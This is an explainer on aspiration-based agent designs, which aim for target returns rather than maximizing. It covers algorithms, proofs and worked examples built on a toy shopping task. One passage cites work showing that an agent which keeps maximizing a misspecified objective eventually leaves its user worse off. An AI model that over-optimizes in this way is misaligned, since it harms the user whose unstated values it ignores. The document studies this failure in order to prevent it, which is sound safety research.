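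The team thinks the problem is that all these criteria depend only on the next step, not on what the agent will do later. Suppose the agent instead minimizes the sum of the squared daily changes over the whole week. With n days left and x apples still to harvest, the lowest possible sum is x²/n, which the agent achieves by harvesting x/n apples a day. It therefore harvests two apples every day, for a sum of 28, while both six-apple schedules have a sum of 76. A planner can compute such criteria backwards from the end of the task, as it does expected returns.

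This fixes the apple example, but someone has to know in advance to avoid large daily harvests. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* adopts the working hypothesis that there are useful safety criteria largely independent of particular human values. It also advises against strictly minimizing any such criterion, since the criterion could turn out to be another misspecified objective.

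### What the metrics leave out

A feasible set describes only the metrics the user chose to track. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent in a world with limited resources, whose objective omits some things its user cares about. Under certain conditions, continuing to maximize this objective eventually makes the user worse off.

Heitzig's team simulated a related problem, in which an agent divides a budget among several goods using inaccurate estimates of how much a household values each. The plan with the highest estimated value was also the best on average when the errors were moderate, but plans around the 95th percentile did better when the errors were much larger. If the estimated value of one good is close to zero, the agent buys almost none of it, and in this model the household's loss has no upper limit.

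Moving a target inwards can even make an untracked outcome worse. Suppose the household in the shopping task tracks only the averages but hates it when the agent comes home without apples. This never happens under the only policy that achieves the corner (3,1), but it happens on at least a quarter of trips under even the best policy for the central target (3,2), so the household is worse off with the central target. To prevent this, the household has to add trips without apples as a third metric and limit their probability.

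## Passing a target from state to action to next state

An agent with a target for the whole task keeps a current target and revises it twice per step, once when it chooses an action and once when it sees the next state. It needs these revisions because what it should aim for partway through depends on what it has done and what happened as a result. For example, an agent that wants to average two apples per trip should aim for two at the market if it walked there, but four if it took the bus, to make up for the trips on which the bus never arrives.

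With a single metric, every feasible set is an interval between the returns of the minimizing and the maximizing policy. Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the ends of V(s), and Q_min(s,a) and Q_max(s,a) the ends of Q(s,a). If the agent in the shopping task tracks only apples, the ranges are:

| Situation | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| At the market | 0 | 6 |
| At home, after choosing to stay | 0 | 0 |
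| At home, after choosing to walk | 0 | 6 |
| At home, after choosing the bus | 0 | 3 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 | 6 |

### Tossing one coin

The simplest correct method needs no revised targets at all. To average e, the agent tosses a biased coin before it sets out. With probability

p = (e − V_min(s₀)) / (V_max(s₀) − V_min(s₀))

it follows the maximizing policy to the end, and otherwise the minimizing one. Its expected return is (1 − p)·V_min(s₀) + p·V_max(s₀) = e. For an average of two apples, it buys a large pack on one trip in three and comes home with nothing on the others.

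*Playing Stochastic Games Precisely* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2012) uses this argument to show that an agent in a Markov decision process can achieve exactly any value between the minimum and the maximum. For expected totals, the agent has to remember only one bit, the result of the toss. One motivating example is a gambling machine whose expected payout should equal the legal minimum, since a lower payout is illegal and a higher one reduces profits.

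Heitzig's team rejects this method, because it is the coin toss with which the climate agent in the previous section chose between two disasters.

The agent could instead take the maximizing action with a fixed probability q at every step, and the minimizing action otherwise. The expected return changes continuously from the minimum at q = 0 to the maximum at q = 1, so some q gives the target. Heitzig's team finds it unclear how to compute q in practice. With a known model, though, one backward pass gives the expected return for any q, so a planner can approximate the right value by bisection. If the minimizing action at home is to stay there, the shopping agent averages 6q² apples, and a target of two requires q ≈ 0.58. The earlier objection that every action is extreme still applies.

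*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), an internship report supervised by Heitzig, studies a milder version. In every state, the agent aims for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the value of its worst action to that of its best, and it values each action assuming it will follow the same rule later. With λ = 1/2, the shopping agent averages three apples once it is at the market. At home, its best action is therefore worth three apples and its worst none, so from there it averages only 1.5, a quarter of the maximum. If actions affect rewards but not the next state, the average grows in proportion to λ. Otherwise the user can't tell from λ alone what the agent will achieve.

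### Consistency and feasibility

A method that passes on targets has to meet two requirements. Let e be the target in state s, eₐ the target for action a, and e_{s′} the target in the next state s′.

**Consistency** means that the new targets average back to the old one. If the agent chooses action a with probability p(a), this requires

Σₐ p(a)·eₐ = e,

Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′)·(f(s,a,s′) + e_{s′}) = eₐ.

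**Feasibility** means that the agent can reach every new target, so eₐ lies in Q(s,a) and e_{s′} lies in V(s′).

The agent picks the probabilities in the first equation, but the environment fixes them in the second, so there the agent can adjust only the targets. Aiming for a fixed fraction λ in every state meets the feasibility requirement but not the consistency requirement, while the most obvious way to update a target meets only the consistency requirement.

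### Why subtracting the reward fails

That obvious way is the hard update, which subtracts what the agent has just received:

e_{s′} = eₐ − f(s,a,s′).

If an agent's target is ten apples and it picks three, its new target is seven. Subtracting the reward received keeps the targets consistent, because f(s,a,s′) + e_{s′} equals eₐ for every next state s′. However, the new target may not be feasible from s′.

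Dumas gives an example with a target of 10 and a first action that leads to either of two states with equal probability. On one branch the agent receives 15, so its new target is −5. It can't receive negative reward, so the run ends with a total of 15. On the other branch it receives 1, which makes its new target 9, and then receives 9 for a total of 10. The average total is 12.5 instead of 10, although the agent knew all the rewards in advance and hit its target exactly on the second branch.

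Replacing −5 with the nearest feasible value makes no difference, because the first branch still ends with 15. To average 10, the agent has to end the second branch with 5, so it must aim for 4 there instead of 9. The hard update can't make this correction, because it uses only the branch that occurred.

The same thing happens in the shopping task. If the agent aims for two apples and takes the bus, the ride changes nothing, so the hard update leaves the target at two. The agent gets two apples if it reaches the market and none if the bus doesn't arrive, so it averages one.

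Agents that learn to aim for a given return can make a related mistake. A decision transformer learns from recorded runs which actions tend to go with which return, and the user then asks it for a particular return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this fails in some random environments even with infinite data, because a run may have reached its return by luck. Suppose the records come from a shopper who chooses uniformly at random, and a third of the trips that brought home six apples went by bus. An agent that imitates those trips takes the bus a third of the time, misses the market on half of its bus trips, and averages five apples instead of six. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success in the records and what the agent is judged on. Here, a recorded trip counts as a success if it happened to bring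 home six apples, but the user wants an average of six.

### The interval algorithm

Heitzig's team meets both requirements by working with the ranges. In a state s with target e, the agent does the following:

1. For each action a, it clips e to the action's range. The action's target eₐ is e itself if Q(s,a) contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of Q(s,a).
2. It picks an under-achieving action a⁻, whose target is at most e, and an over-achieving action a⁺, whose target is at least e.
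3. It chooses a⁺ with probability p = (e − e_{a⁻}) / (e_{a⁺} − e_{a⁻}), and a⁻ otherwise. If the two targets are equal, any probability will do.
4. It computes the relative position of the chosen action's target in that action's range, λ = (eₐ − Q_min(s,a)) / (Q_max(s,a) − Q_min(s,a)).
5. It takes the action, observes the next state s′, and sets the new target at the same relative position there: e_{s′} = V_min(s′) + λ·(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

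The last two steps do the rescaling. Suitable actions for step 2 always exist, because some action attains the lowest average V_min(s) and some action attains the highest.

Suppose the agent is at home with a target of two apples. Clipping sets the target to 0 for staying and to 2 for walking or taking the bus. The range for taking the bus is [0,3], so a target of 2 is two thirds of the way up. If the agent reaches the market, where the range is [0,6], its new target is also two thirds of the way up, at 4. If the bus is late, the task ends and the only possible target is 0. The new targets average ½·4 + ½·0 = 2, as consistency requires.

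At the market, the agent can reach its target of 4 by buying a large pack with probability 1/3 and a small pack otherwise. It can also reach the target by buying a large pack with probability 2/3 and leaving otherwise. The algorithm allows either, so the agent can choose between them using safety criteria or at random.

Some actions, however, are never chosen. Staying at home falls short of the target, and clipping gives each of the other two actions a target of exactly 2. When the agent pairs staying at home with either of them, it chooses the other action with probability 1. In general, an action whose range excludes the target has a positive probability only if the agent pairs it with an action that misses the target on the other side.

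In Dumas's example, suppose the agent can also take 0 instead of 9 on the second branch. The first action's expected return then ranges from 8 to 12.5, and the target of 10 is four ninths of the way up that range. Four ninths of the way from 0 to 9 is 4, which is the correction that the hard update missed. The agent averages 4 on that branch by taking the 9 with probability 4/9.

### The proof

The claim is that an agent with a feasible target attains it on average, wherever it starts. In a terminal state, the only feasible target is 0, and the agent receives nothing more, so the claim is true there. Now suppose it holds for every state that can follow action a in state s. An agent that has chosen a with a target at relative position λ then has the expected return

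Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′)·(f(s,a,s′) + (1 − λ)·V_min(s′) + λ·V_max(s′))

= (1 − λ)·Q_min(s,a) + λ·Q_max(s,a) = eₐ.

The first equality follows from splitting the sum in two and applying the ordinary Bellman equation to the minimizing and maximizing policies. We can split the sum this way because λ is the same for every next state. The choice between a⁻ and a⁺ then gives (1 − p)·e_{a⁻} + p·e_{a⁺} = e, so the claim also holds in s. By backward induction from the end of the task, it holds in every state.

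Dumas proves that rescaling is consistent for any lower and upper bounds on the actions' values, not only the minimum and maximum. The algebra works for any two functions of the state, provided that the action's range is computed from them through the Bellman equation. However, the agent can reach a target between two bounds only if it can attain the bounds themselves. The more moderate reference policies described earlier therefore also work here.

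### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the transition probabilities to compute the ranges and to average over the possible next states, and both uses require the model to be correct. If the bus really arrives only 40 per cent of the time, the agent still aims for four apples at the market but averages 1.6 instead of 2. A later section covers such errors.

It also requires the task to end. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent can wait at home for free. Waiting has the range [0,6], so the agent can wait with a target of two apples, return to the same state with the same target, and wait again. Every step is consistent and feasible, but the agent never buys anything. This can't happen in an acyclic process.

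Discounting also rules out waiting forever. With a discount factor γ below 1, consistency implies that the expected return of the first n steps plus γⁿ times the average remaining target equals the original target. Feasible targets are bounded, so the second term shrinks to zero as n grows. If the agent keeps waiting, each wait divides its target by γ, until the target is too high to meet by waiting again.

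The second consistency equation works only when the probabilities it averages over are known. Chen and colleagues study games in which they are not, because an opponent controls some of the moves and tries to make the expected value differ from the target. Tossing one coin at the start no longer works, because the opponent can change the average by deliberately playing badly. For games that are certain to end, the paper constructs a strategy that keeps the current target the same through each of the opponent's moves. After each such move, the agent tosses a new coin to choose between minimizing and maximizing, with the probability set so that the expected value again equals the target.

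The hard update is necessary, rather than a mistake, when an opponent chooses the next state. The agent can't offset one branch against another, so it must be able to reach the same total on all of them. The range at an opponent's move is therefore the overlap of the ranges that may follow. If an opponent decided whether the bus arrives, the ranges {0} and [0,6] would overlap only at 0, so zero would be the only average the agent could guarantee by taking the bus.

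Chen and colleagues also show that such strategies need at most two memory values per state for expected totals if the agent updates its memory at random. An agent that updates its memory by a fixed rule may need exponentially many, because it has to remember what the opponent did so it can compensate at the end.

### Luck that the agent ignores

The rescaling formula accounts for reward only on average, through the ends of Q(s,a), and doesn't include the reward just received. If a merchant sometimes adds a free apple and the state doesn't record it, the agent then acts the same whether or not it got the apple.

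When an action has only one possible next state and a fixed reward, rescaling and the hard update give the same new target. Q(s,a) is then V(s′) shifted by the reward, so the point in V(s′) with the same relative position as the old target in Q(s,a) is the old target minus the reward.

When results are random, rescaling can leave the total more variable than necessary. Suppose the agent first receives zero or two apples with equal probability, and can then take zero, one or two more. For a target of two, the relative position is 1/2, so the agent takes one more apple in either case and ends with one or three. The hard update would give it targets of two and zero, both feasible, so it would always end with exactly two apples.

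A planner could combine the two methods by looking for a common total c. For each next state, it subtracts the reward from c and clips the result to V(s′). It adjusts c until the new targets are consistent. This keeps the spread of the expected totals as small as consistency and feasibility allow. The result matches the hard update in the last example. It also matches rescaling in Dumas's example, because the first branch there can only end with 15.

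The drawback is that the planner has to consider every possible next state before it can set the target for any of them. With rescaling, the agent needs only the ranges of the action and of the state it reached, so rescaling also suits agents that learn from experience and don't know which other states they could have reached.

### Clipping or rescaling at the action step

The algorithm clips the target before an action and rescales it afterwards. It could also rescale before the action, by giving each action a target at the same relative position in Q(s,a) as e has in V(s). Heitzig's team considered this because clipping sometimes puts the target at the end of an action's range, and an agent that then takes that action has to behave like a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task.

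They decided against rescaling the target because of a simple example. An agent can buy zero or one apple a day for two days and wants one apple in total. On the first day, V(s) is [0,2], and the target of 1 is its midpoint. Buying nothing has the range [0,1] and buying one has the range [1,2], so rescaling gives them targets of 0.5 and 1.5. Neither equals 1, so the agent tosses a fair coin to choose an action. Whatever it does, its target on the second day is 0.5, and it tosses the coin again. It ends up with zero, one or two apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

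With clipping, both actions keep the target of 1, since both ranges contain it. If the agent buys an apple on the first day, its target for the second day is 0, and if it doesn't, its target is 1. Either way it gets exactly one apple. The difference grows with the length of the task. Over 30 days with a target of 15, rescaling leads to 30 independent coin tosses, so the total has a standard deviation of about 2.7 apples, while clipping still gives exactly 15.

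### From a point to an interval

A user who accepts any average between 1.5 and 2.5 apples can give the agent that interval instead of the point 2. The two requirements then become inclusions. In the general scheme of Dima and colleagues, the agent looks for sets Eₐ inside Q(s,a) and E_{s′} inside V(s′) with

Σₐ p(a)·Eₐ ⊆ E,

Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′)·(f(s,a,s′) + E_{s′}) ⊆ Eₐ.

The induction works as before. Whatever average the agent attains within each later set, the overall average lies in E.

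Heitzig's team adapts the interval algorithm for a single metric by giving each action the interval within Q(s,a) that is as wide as E and closest to it. If Q(s,a) is narrower than E, the action gets all of Q(s,a). The agent uses the midpoints of these intervals to pick the under-achieving and over-achieving actions and to compute p. After the action, it rescales both ends of the interval.

No action's interval may be wider than the state's. The mixture of two intervals has a width between theirs, so if neither is wider than E, and their midpoints average to the midpoint of E, the mixture lies inside E for any p. With a wider interval, the mixture could extend beyond E. For example, if the agent with E = [1.5, 2.5] gave walking the interval [0, 4], the midpoint would be right, so it could choose to walk for certain. At the market, it would then accept an average of zero or four apples, both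 of which are outside E.

The rule is stricter than necessary. Walking with the interval [3,5] half the time and staying at home otherwise gives exactly [1.5, 2.5], although [3,5] is twice as wide as E. But the agent sets each action's interval before choosing which other action to mix it with, and therefore before it knows p. Heitzig's team chose to treat each action separately because checking all pairs or larger combinations would take too much computation.

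Mixing by midpoints and rescaling both ends of an interval both preserve the midpoint. By the same induction, the agent's expected return is always exactly the midpoint of the original interval, whatever the interval's width. The width still affects how the agent behaves along the way, because it keeps the midpoint of each action's interval away from the ends of that action's range.

To see this, suppose the agent can't leave the market without buying a pack, as in the project's own version of the task. Walking then has the range [3,6]. With a target of two apples, the agent might pick staying and walking as its two candidates:

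| How the agent sets the target for walking | Average it aims for at the market | Probability of walking | Probability of a large pack at the market | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clipping the point 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| clipping the interval [1.5, 2.5] | 3.5 | 4/7 | 1/6 | 3.7 |
| rescaling the point 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5 |

All three agents average two apples. Only the first has to minimize once it reaches the market, but the totals of the other two vary more. The user can choose a compromise between the two point methods by setting the interval's width.

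### Using the width to choose actions

Dima and colleagues use the interval differently. In their algorithm for one metric, the agent first picks any action, then mixes in a counteracting action from the other side with just enough probability to stay inside E. Suppose that in the original shopping task E = [1.5, 2.5] and the agent first picks staying at home. If it gives walking the single point 2 as its target, it can stay at home a quarter of the time, because the average of ¾·2 = 1.5 is still in E. If it gives walking the full interval [1.5, 2.5], it can never stay at home, since any chance of doing so would allow averages below 1.5. The wider target leaves more freedom later but less now, which is the trade-off described in the previous section.

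In another method for passing the interval on to the next state, the agent rescales only the midpoint, places a copy of the action's interval around the result, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit into V(s′). For the bus and the interval [1.5, 2.5], the new interval is [3.5, 4.5] at the market and {0} if the bus is late. These average to [1.75, 2.25], so half the width is lost. Rescaling both ends gives [3, 5] and {0}, which average to the original interval. The loss is accepted because the shifted copy also works for several metrics, where rescaling a whole set can produce averages outside the original set.

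The choice also affects a satisficer. Suppose the agent can reach the market only by bus, so it averages at most three apples, and the user wants at least two. Its interval is then [2,3]. If the agent rescales both ends, it arrives at the market with [4,6], and it may still maximize by always buying a large pack. If it uses the shifted copy, it arrives with [4.5, 5.5]. Maximizing would then exceed the upper end, although the user never set an upper limit. Dima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent that starts as a satisficer avoids maximization in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

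## Shifting and shrinking aspiration sets with several metrics

With one metric, an agent passes on an interval by moving its two ends, but with several metrics, the aspiration set can have any convex shape, and the agent has to fit it into feasible sets of other shapes. The 2024 algorithm of Dima and colleagues uses the reference simplices, so each step needs only small linear programs. The agent first chooses an action and an action-aspiration, then turns that action-aspiration into a state-aspiration for the state it reaches. We start with the second step because it is simpler.

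The examples use the shopping task with the reference simplex that covers 60 per cent of the pentagon. At home, the simplex's corners are the returns of walking to buy a small pack (3,1), walking to buy a large pack (6,4), and taking the bus but buying nothing (0,1).

### Tracing one point to the next state

Suppose the agent has chosen action a and its target is a single point c in the action's reference simplex. It writes c as a weighted average of the corners, then applies the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex:

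c = Σᵢ λᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s,a),

ρ_{s′}(c) = Σᵢ λᵢ V^{πᵢ}(s′).

The function ρ_{s′} is the tracing map. By the Bellman equation for the reference policies, the traced points average back to the original one:

Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + ρ_{s′}(c)) = c.

If the agent takes the bus and reaches the market, the map sends (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 1), (3, 3) to (6, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). It doubles the apples, and it subtracts the one-euro fare from the euros before doubling them. A target of 1.5 apples for 1.83 euros therefore becomes 3 apples for 1.67 euros. If the bus is late, every target becomes (0, 0). Averaging the two cases and adding the fare gives the original target of 1.5 apples for 1.83 euros.

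In a flat simplex, a point can have several sets of weights. The agent can still trace the point if it chooses one set before it sees the next state. If it used different weights in different next states, the new targets might not average back to c.

### Why the agent can't trace the whole set

*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposed an extension that applies the tracing map to every point of the action-aspiration. Each point then averages back correctly, but the whole set may not.

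Suppose an action leads to an apple stall or a pear stall with equal probability, and the two metrics are how many more apples and pears the agent buys than planned. The tracing map sends (x,y) to (2x,0) at the apple stall and to (0,2y) at the pear stall. The action-aspiration is the diagonal from (−1,−1) to (1,1), so the average surplus of apples must equal the average surplus of pears.

If the agent traces the whole diagonal, it may aim for any surplus from −2 to 2 at either stall. If it aims for 2 at the apple stall and −2 at the pear stall, it averages (1,−1), which is not on the diagonal. The possible averages fill the square with corners (−1,−1), (1,−1), (1,1) and (−1,1). They can leave the diagonal because the agent's choice at one stall does not constrain its choice at the other.

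Tracing the whole set works when every map only shifts the set and scales it by a non-negative factor. This always holds with one metric if the reference policies are the minimizing and maximizing ones. It also holds in the bus example, where the maps scale by 2 at the market and by 0 if the bus is late. But with several metrics, the maps can stretch the set in different directions in different next states.

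### Copying the set around one traced point

Dima and colleagues therefore trace only one point and rebuild the set around it:

1. Take the average of the corners of the action-aspiration Eₐ as the anchor c.
2. Trace the anchor to ρ_{s′}(c).
3. Place a copy of Eₐ around the traced anchor.
4. If the copy doesn't fit into the reference simplex of s′, shrink it towards the traced anchor until it does.

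The new state-aspiration is

E_{s′} = ρ_{s′}(c) + r · (Eₐ − c),

where r is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the result lies in V^R(s′).

With r = 1 in every next state, the average of the copies is exactly Eₐ, because the traced anchors average to c and the copies all have the same convex shape. Shrinking a convex set towards one of its own points only removes points, so with smaller r the average still lies in Eₐ. Some r always works, since r = 0 leaves only the traced anchor, which is always in the simplex.

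At both stalls, the anchor stays at (0,0). The diagonal doesn't fit into either simplex, since the agent can change only one metric at each stall, so both copies shrink to a point. The agent then buys the planned amounts on average, which meets the goal but gives up all the leeway the user allowed.

To compute r, the agent can take each facet of the simplex and divide the distance from the traced anchor to the facet by how far the copy extends from the anchor in that direction. The smallest of these ratios, capped at 1, is r. The result doesn't depend on any other possible next state, so the agent can wait until it observes the next state and compute only one new set.

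### One free choice and several to balance it

Choosing an action is harder, because the agent has to combine actions whose simplices may lie on different sides of the state-aspiration. Suppose the agent is at home and the user accepts an average of 2.5 to 3 apples for 1.25 to 1.75 euros. This aspiration set E is a square with centre x = (2.75, 1.5), and it lies inside the reference simplex for home. With d metrics, the agent proceeds as follows:

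1. For each corner V^{πᵢ}(s) of the state's simplex, it draws the segment from x to the corner. The directional action set Aᵢ contains the actions whose simplices meet this segment.
2. It picks a free candidate a₀ from all actions, and one balancing candidate aᵢ from each of the d + 1 directional sets.
3. It fits a shifted and shrunken copy of E into each candidate's simplex. It shifts the copy towards corner i for a balancing candidate, and towards the average of the corners of the action's own simplex for the free candidate. Among all positions in that direction, it looks for the largest copy that fits, up to a size limit r_max, and then uses the shortest shift that allows this size.
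4. It solves a linear program for the probabilities p₀, …, p_{d+1}. The program maximizes p₀ on the condition that Σᵢ pᵢE_{aᵢ} lies in E.
5. It draws a candidate with these probabilities, takes the action and remembers its action-aspiration.

The directional sets are never empty, because the simplex of the action πᵢ(s) contains the corner V^{πᵢ}(s). The sketch in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* had only the balancing candidates. Adding the free candidate lets a designer propose any action in any state, including an action that lies in no directional set.

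The triangle for walking has corners (0,0), (3,1) and (6,4). It contains x, so it meets all three segments and walking is in every directional set. The triangle for the bus meets only one segment, and only at its endpoint (0,1). The agent can choose to stay at home only as the free candidate.

When walking is the free candidate, one corner of the square, 2.5 apples for 1.75 euros, lies outside the triangle. Points in the triangle satisfy 2a − 3e ≥ 0, where a is apples and e is euros. The left side is 1 at x and falls by 1.25 between x and the excluded corner, so the square has to shrink to 1/1.25 = 80 per cent of its width. Moving the square towards the triangle's centre, (3, 1.67), doesn't help, because that direction is parallel to the side of the triangle that the square crosses. The square therefore stays centred at x and shrinks to [2.55, 2.95] × [1.3, 1.7].

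With no size limit (r_max = 1), the sets are:

| Role and direction | Action | Width compared with E | New centre (apples, euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | walk | 80% | (2.75, 1.5) |
| free | bus | 53% | (1.56, 1.82) |
| free | stay | a single point | (0, 0) |
| balancing, towards (3,1) | walk | 100% | (2.78, 1.44) |
| balancing, towards (6,4) | walk | 80% | (2.75, 1.5) |
| balancing, towards (0,1) | walk | 80% | (2.75, 1.5) |
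| balancing, towards (0,1) | bus | a single point | (0, 1) |

If the free candidate is to walk, its set lies inside E, so the linear program gives it probability 1. If it is the bus, its set extends down to 1.42 apples, while the best balancing set for walking extends down to 2.55. The mixture may not go below 2.5 apples, so

1.42·p₀ + 2.55·(1 − p₀) ≥ 2.5.

The agent therefore takes the bus with probability at most 4.4 per cent and walks otherwise. The same calculation gives 2 per cent for staying at home.

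If the agent takes the bus and arrives at the market, the tracing map sends the anchor (1.56, 1.82) to (3.11, 1.64), and the copy fits without further shrinking. If the bus is late, the only possible target is (0,0). The average of these two next sets is half as wide as the set for the bus, so the agent has lost some leeway.

### Why suitable probabilities always exist

Dima and colleagues prove that the linear program always has a solution by setting p₀ to zero and using only the balancing candidates. Let zᵢ = ℓᵢ(V^{πᵢ}(s) − x) be the shift of candidate i, with ℓᵢ ≥ 0. Since x lies in the state's simplex, there are weights p′ᵢ, adding up to 1, with

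Σᵢ p′ᵢ (V^{πᵢ}(s) − x) = 0.

If every ℓᵢ is positive, the agent can choose probabilities pᵢ proportional to p′ᵢ/ℓᵢ, which makes the shifts cancel: Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ = 0. Each action-aspiration lies in E + zᵢ, because shrinking only removes points. Therefore

Σᵢ pᵢE_{aᵢ} ⊆ E + Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ = E.

The published proof describes each shift as a positive multiple of V^{πᵢ}(s) − x, which leaves out shifts of zero, such as two of the shifts for walking. But if some ℓᵢ is zero, candidate i's set already lies in E, so the agent can choose that candidate with probability 1.

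Together with the argument for next states, this shows that the average return lies in E₀ if the model is correct and the reference simplex at the start contains E₀. The proof uses backward induction from the end of the task, as with one metric.

### How much computation each step takes

Let the aspiration set have k_v corners and k_c facets, let |A| be the number of actions, and let L be a precision parameter of the linear programming method. Dima and colleagues give these bounds:

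| Step | Any polytope | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| From action to next state | O([k_c^1.5 d + (d k_v)^1.5] L) | O(d³L) |
| Choosing an action and its aspiration | O([k_v^1.5 d^2.5 \|A\| + (k_v k_c)^1.5 d] L) | O(d⁴\|A\|L) |

Neither bound depends on the number of states, since the planner has already evaluated the reference policies. The shape of the aspiration set makes a large difference. With ten metrics, a simplex has 11 corners, while a box that sets a lower and an upper limit on each metric has 1,024. In the bound for choosing an action, the first term is about 900 times larger for the box than for the simplex, and the second is about 2,200 times larger.

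Much of this extra work is avoidable. All action-aspirations are shifted and shrunken copies of E, so the mixture is also such a copy. Its shift is z = Σ pᵢzᵢ and its size is r = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Let hⱼ be the slack of facet j at the centre x, meaning how far its inequality uⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ is from equality. The mixture lies in E exactly when

uⱼ·z ≤ (1 − r)·hⱼ for every facet j.

The linear program therefore needs only one inequality per facet. For the box with ten metrics, this means 20 inequalities instead of 20 × 1,024.

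### Freedom now or freedom later

The last formula also explains why smaller sets let the agent take unusual actions more often. If the mixture has the same size as E, it can't move. If it is 80 per cent as large, its centre can move a fifth of the way from x to a facet.

In the example, the agent might take the bus only because the set for walking is shrunk. If the user had asked for the smaller square [2.55, 2.95] × [1.3, 1.7] from the start, it would fit into walking's triangle at full size, so without a size limit the agent would always walk.

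A lower limit r_max makes the agent shrink the sets more than they need to fit:

| r_max | Width for walking | Width for the bus | Highest chance of taking the bus | Highest chance of staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 53% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.71 | 71% | 53% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| 0 | a point | a point | 25.3% | 9.1% |

A smaller aspiration set leaves the agent fewer choices at the market. If it arrives with the point (2.75, 1.5) as its target, its only option is to buy a large pack with probability 29.2 per cent, buy a small pack with probability 33.3 per cent, and leave with nothing otherwise. If it arrives with the square that is 80 per cent as wide as E, it can leave with nothing on as few as 17.5 per cent or as many as 57.5 per cent of its visits. A user who dislikes trips without apples would want the agent to keep this choice open.

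Dima and colleagues suggest spreading the loss over the task with the shrinking schedule

r_max(s) = (1 − 1/T(s))^(1/d),

where T(s) is the number of steps left. Scaling a d-dimensional set by r multiplies its volume by r^d, so this schedule multiplies the volume by 1 − 1/T(s). Over ten steps, the volume falls to 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the original, and so on down to zero. With two metrics, the width falls to 95, 89 and 84 per cent in the first three steps. At home in the shopping task there are two steps left, so the limit is 0.71, and at the market it is 0. The schedule sets only an upper limit on the size. If the sets have to shrink further to fit, the agent loses its leeway sooner.

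Shrinking to points uses up all of the user's tolerance in the first decision. When the bus is the free candidate and r_max is 0, the linear program raises p₀ until the mixture touches the edge of E, so the agent averages exactly 2.5 apples, the lowest acceptable number. If the user made the set wide to allow for model errors, the agent may use this margin to take the bus more often.

Even 25 per cent is far below what the goal permits. Every return in E has at least 2.5 − 1.75 = 0.75 more apples than euros. On average, a bus trip yields at most as many apples as euros, and a walking trip yields at most two more apples than euros, so the agent has to walk on at least 37.5 per cent of its trips. It can take the bus on the other 62.5 per cent if it always buys a small pack on bus trips and, when it walks, buys a large pack 39 per cent of the time and a small one otherwise.

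The algorithm misses this mixture because it uses the shortest shifts. Walking can serve the centre x directly, so the algorithm doesn't shift walking's set to the opposite side to balance the bus's set. A designer who wanted more varied actions could shift the balancing sets further, but the return would vary more between runs.

### Choosing the free candidate

The guarantee holds however the agent picks its candidates, so a designer can choose the selection rule with safety in mind. Dima and colleagues suggest scoring each action on several criteria and drawing an action with probability proportional to exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(a)). The scores gⱼ measure what the designer wants to avoid, the weights αⱼ set how much each score matters, and a larger β makes the agent avoid high scores more strictly. They also consider the random draw itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be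 special in a harmful way.

One proposed score is the disordering potential, the largest entropy that the agent could give to the rest of the run if it tried to act unpredictably. It follows from working backwards with

H(s) = log Σₐ exp H(s,a),

H(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (−log T(s,a)(s′) + H(s′)),

where H is zero in terminal states. At the market, the agent has three actions that end the task, so H = log 3 ≈ 1.10. At home, staying scores 0, walking 1.10, and taking the bus 1.24, because the bus adds the uncertainty of its arrival. With β = 1 and no other criteria, the free candidate is to stay with probability 62 per cent, to walk with 21 per cent and to take the bus with 18 per cent.

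The actions themselves have different probabilities from these. Without a size limit, the linear program gives staying and the bus so little weight that the agent still walks on 98 per cent of its trips. If the sets shrink to points, it walks on 90 per cent. The aspiration therefore largely determines the agent's behaviour here, and the safety score has little effect. The score would matter more if many actions could each serve the whole target, since any of them would get probability 1 when it was the free candidate.

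A designer can also compare the agent with a default policy π⁰, for example one learned from people doing similar tasks. The suggested score adds up log(p̂/π⁰(a|s)) over the expected course of the task, so an action scores high if the default policy rarely takes it. The agent's probability of taking the action isn't yet known, so p̂ is a guess such as 1/(d + 2), which is 25 per cent with two metrics. By comparison, the bus gets 4.4 per cent without a size limit.

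Some criteria depend on what the agent will do later. To keep the return from varying too much, the agent can compute the expected squared length of the return vector,

M(s,a,Eₐ) = average over s′ of ‖f(s,a,s′)‖² + 2f(s,a,s′)·V(s′,E_{s′}) + M(s′,E_{s′}),

and subtract the squared length of the expected return. In this formula, V(s′,E_{s′}) is the expected return of the agent's own policy from s′ with the target E_{s′}, and M(s′,E_{s′}) is the average of M over the actions and action-aspirations it may choose there.

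The basic algorithm draws its candidates first and then mixes them, so it doesn't give the overall probability of each action. Finding these probabilities by solving the linear program for every combination of candidates could take up to |A|^(d+2) solves, or 100,000 for ten actions and three metrics. Dima and colleagues also give a version that averages the action-aspirations within each direction and needs only one linear program per state and target. The agent may still have to repeat the calculation for many targets, because different routes to the same state can leave it with different aspiration sets. In the worst case, the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of steps.

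### Clipping instead of shrinking

The supplement to the 2024 paper describes another way to make a set fit, by cutting off the part outside the simplex. In a next state s′, the agent places the full copy around the traced anchor and keeps its intersection with the simplex V^R(s′). This intersection still contains the anchor and lies inside the full copy, so the proofs still hold.

For an action whose simplex doesn't contain x, the agent first shifts E towards the simplex. It stops when the rear edge of E, along the line of travel, has entered the simplex, or when the centre of E is about to leave on the far side. It then cuts off any part of E that is still outside the simplex. When the bus is the free candidate, this keeps 76 per cent of the square's area, while shrinking keeps 28 per cent.

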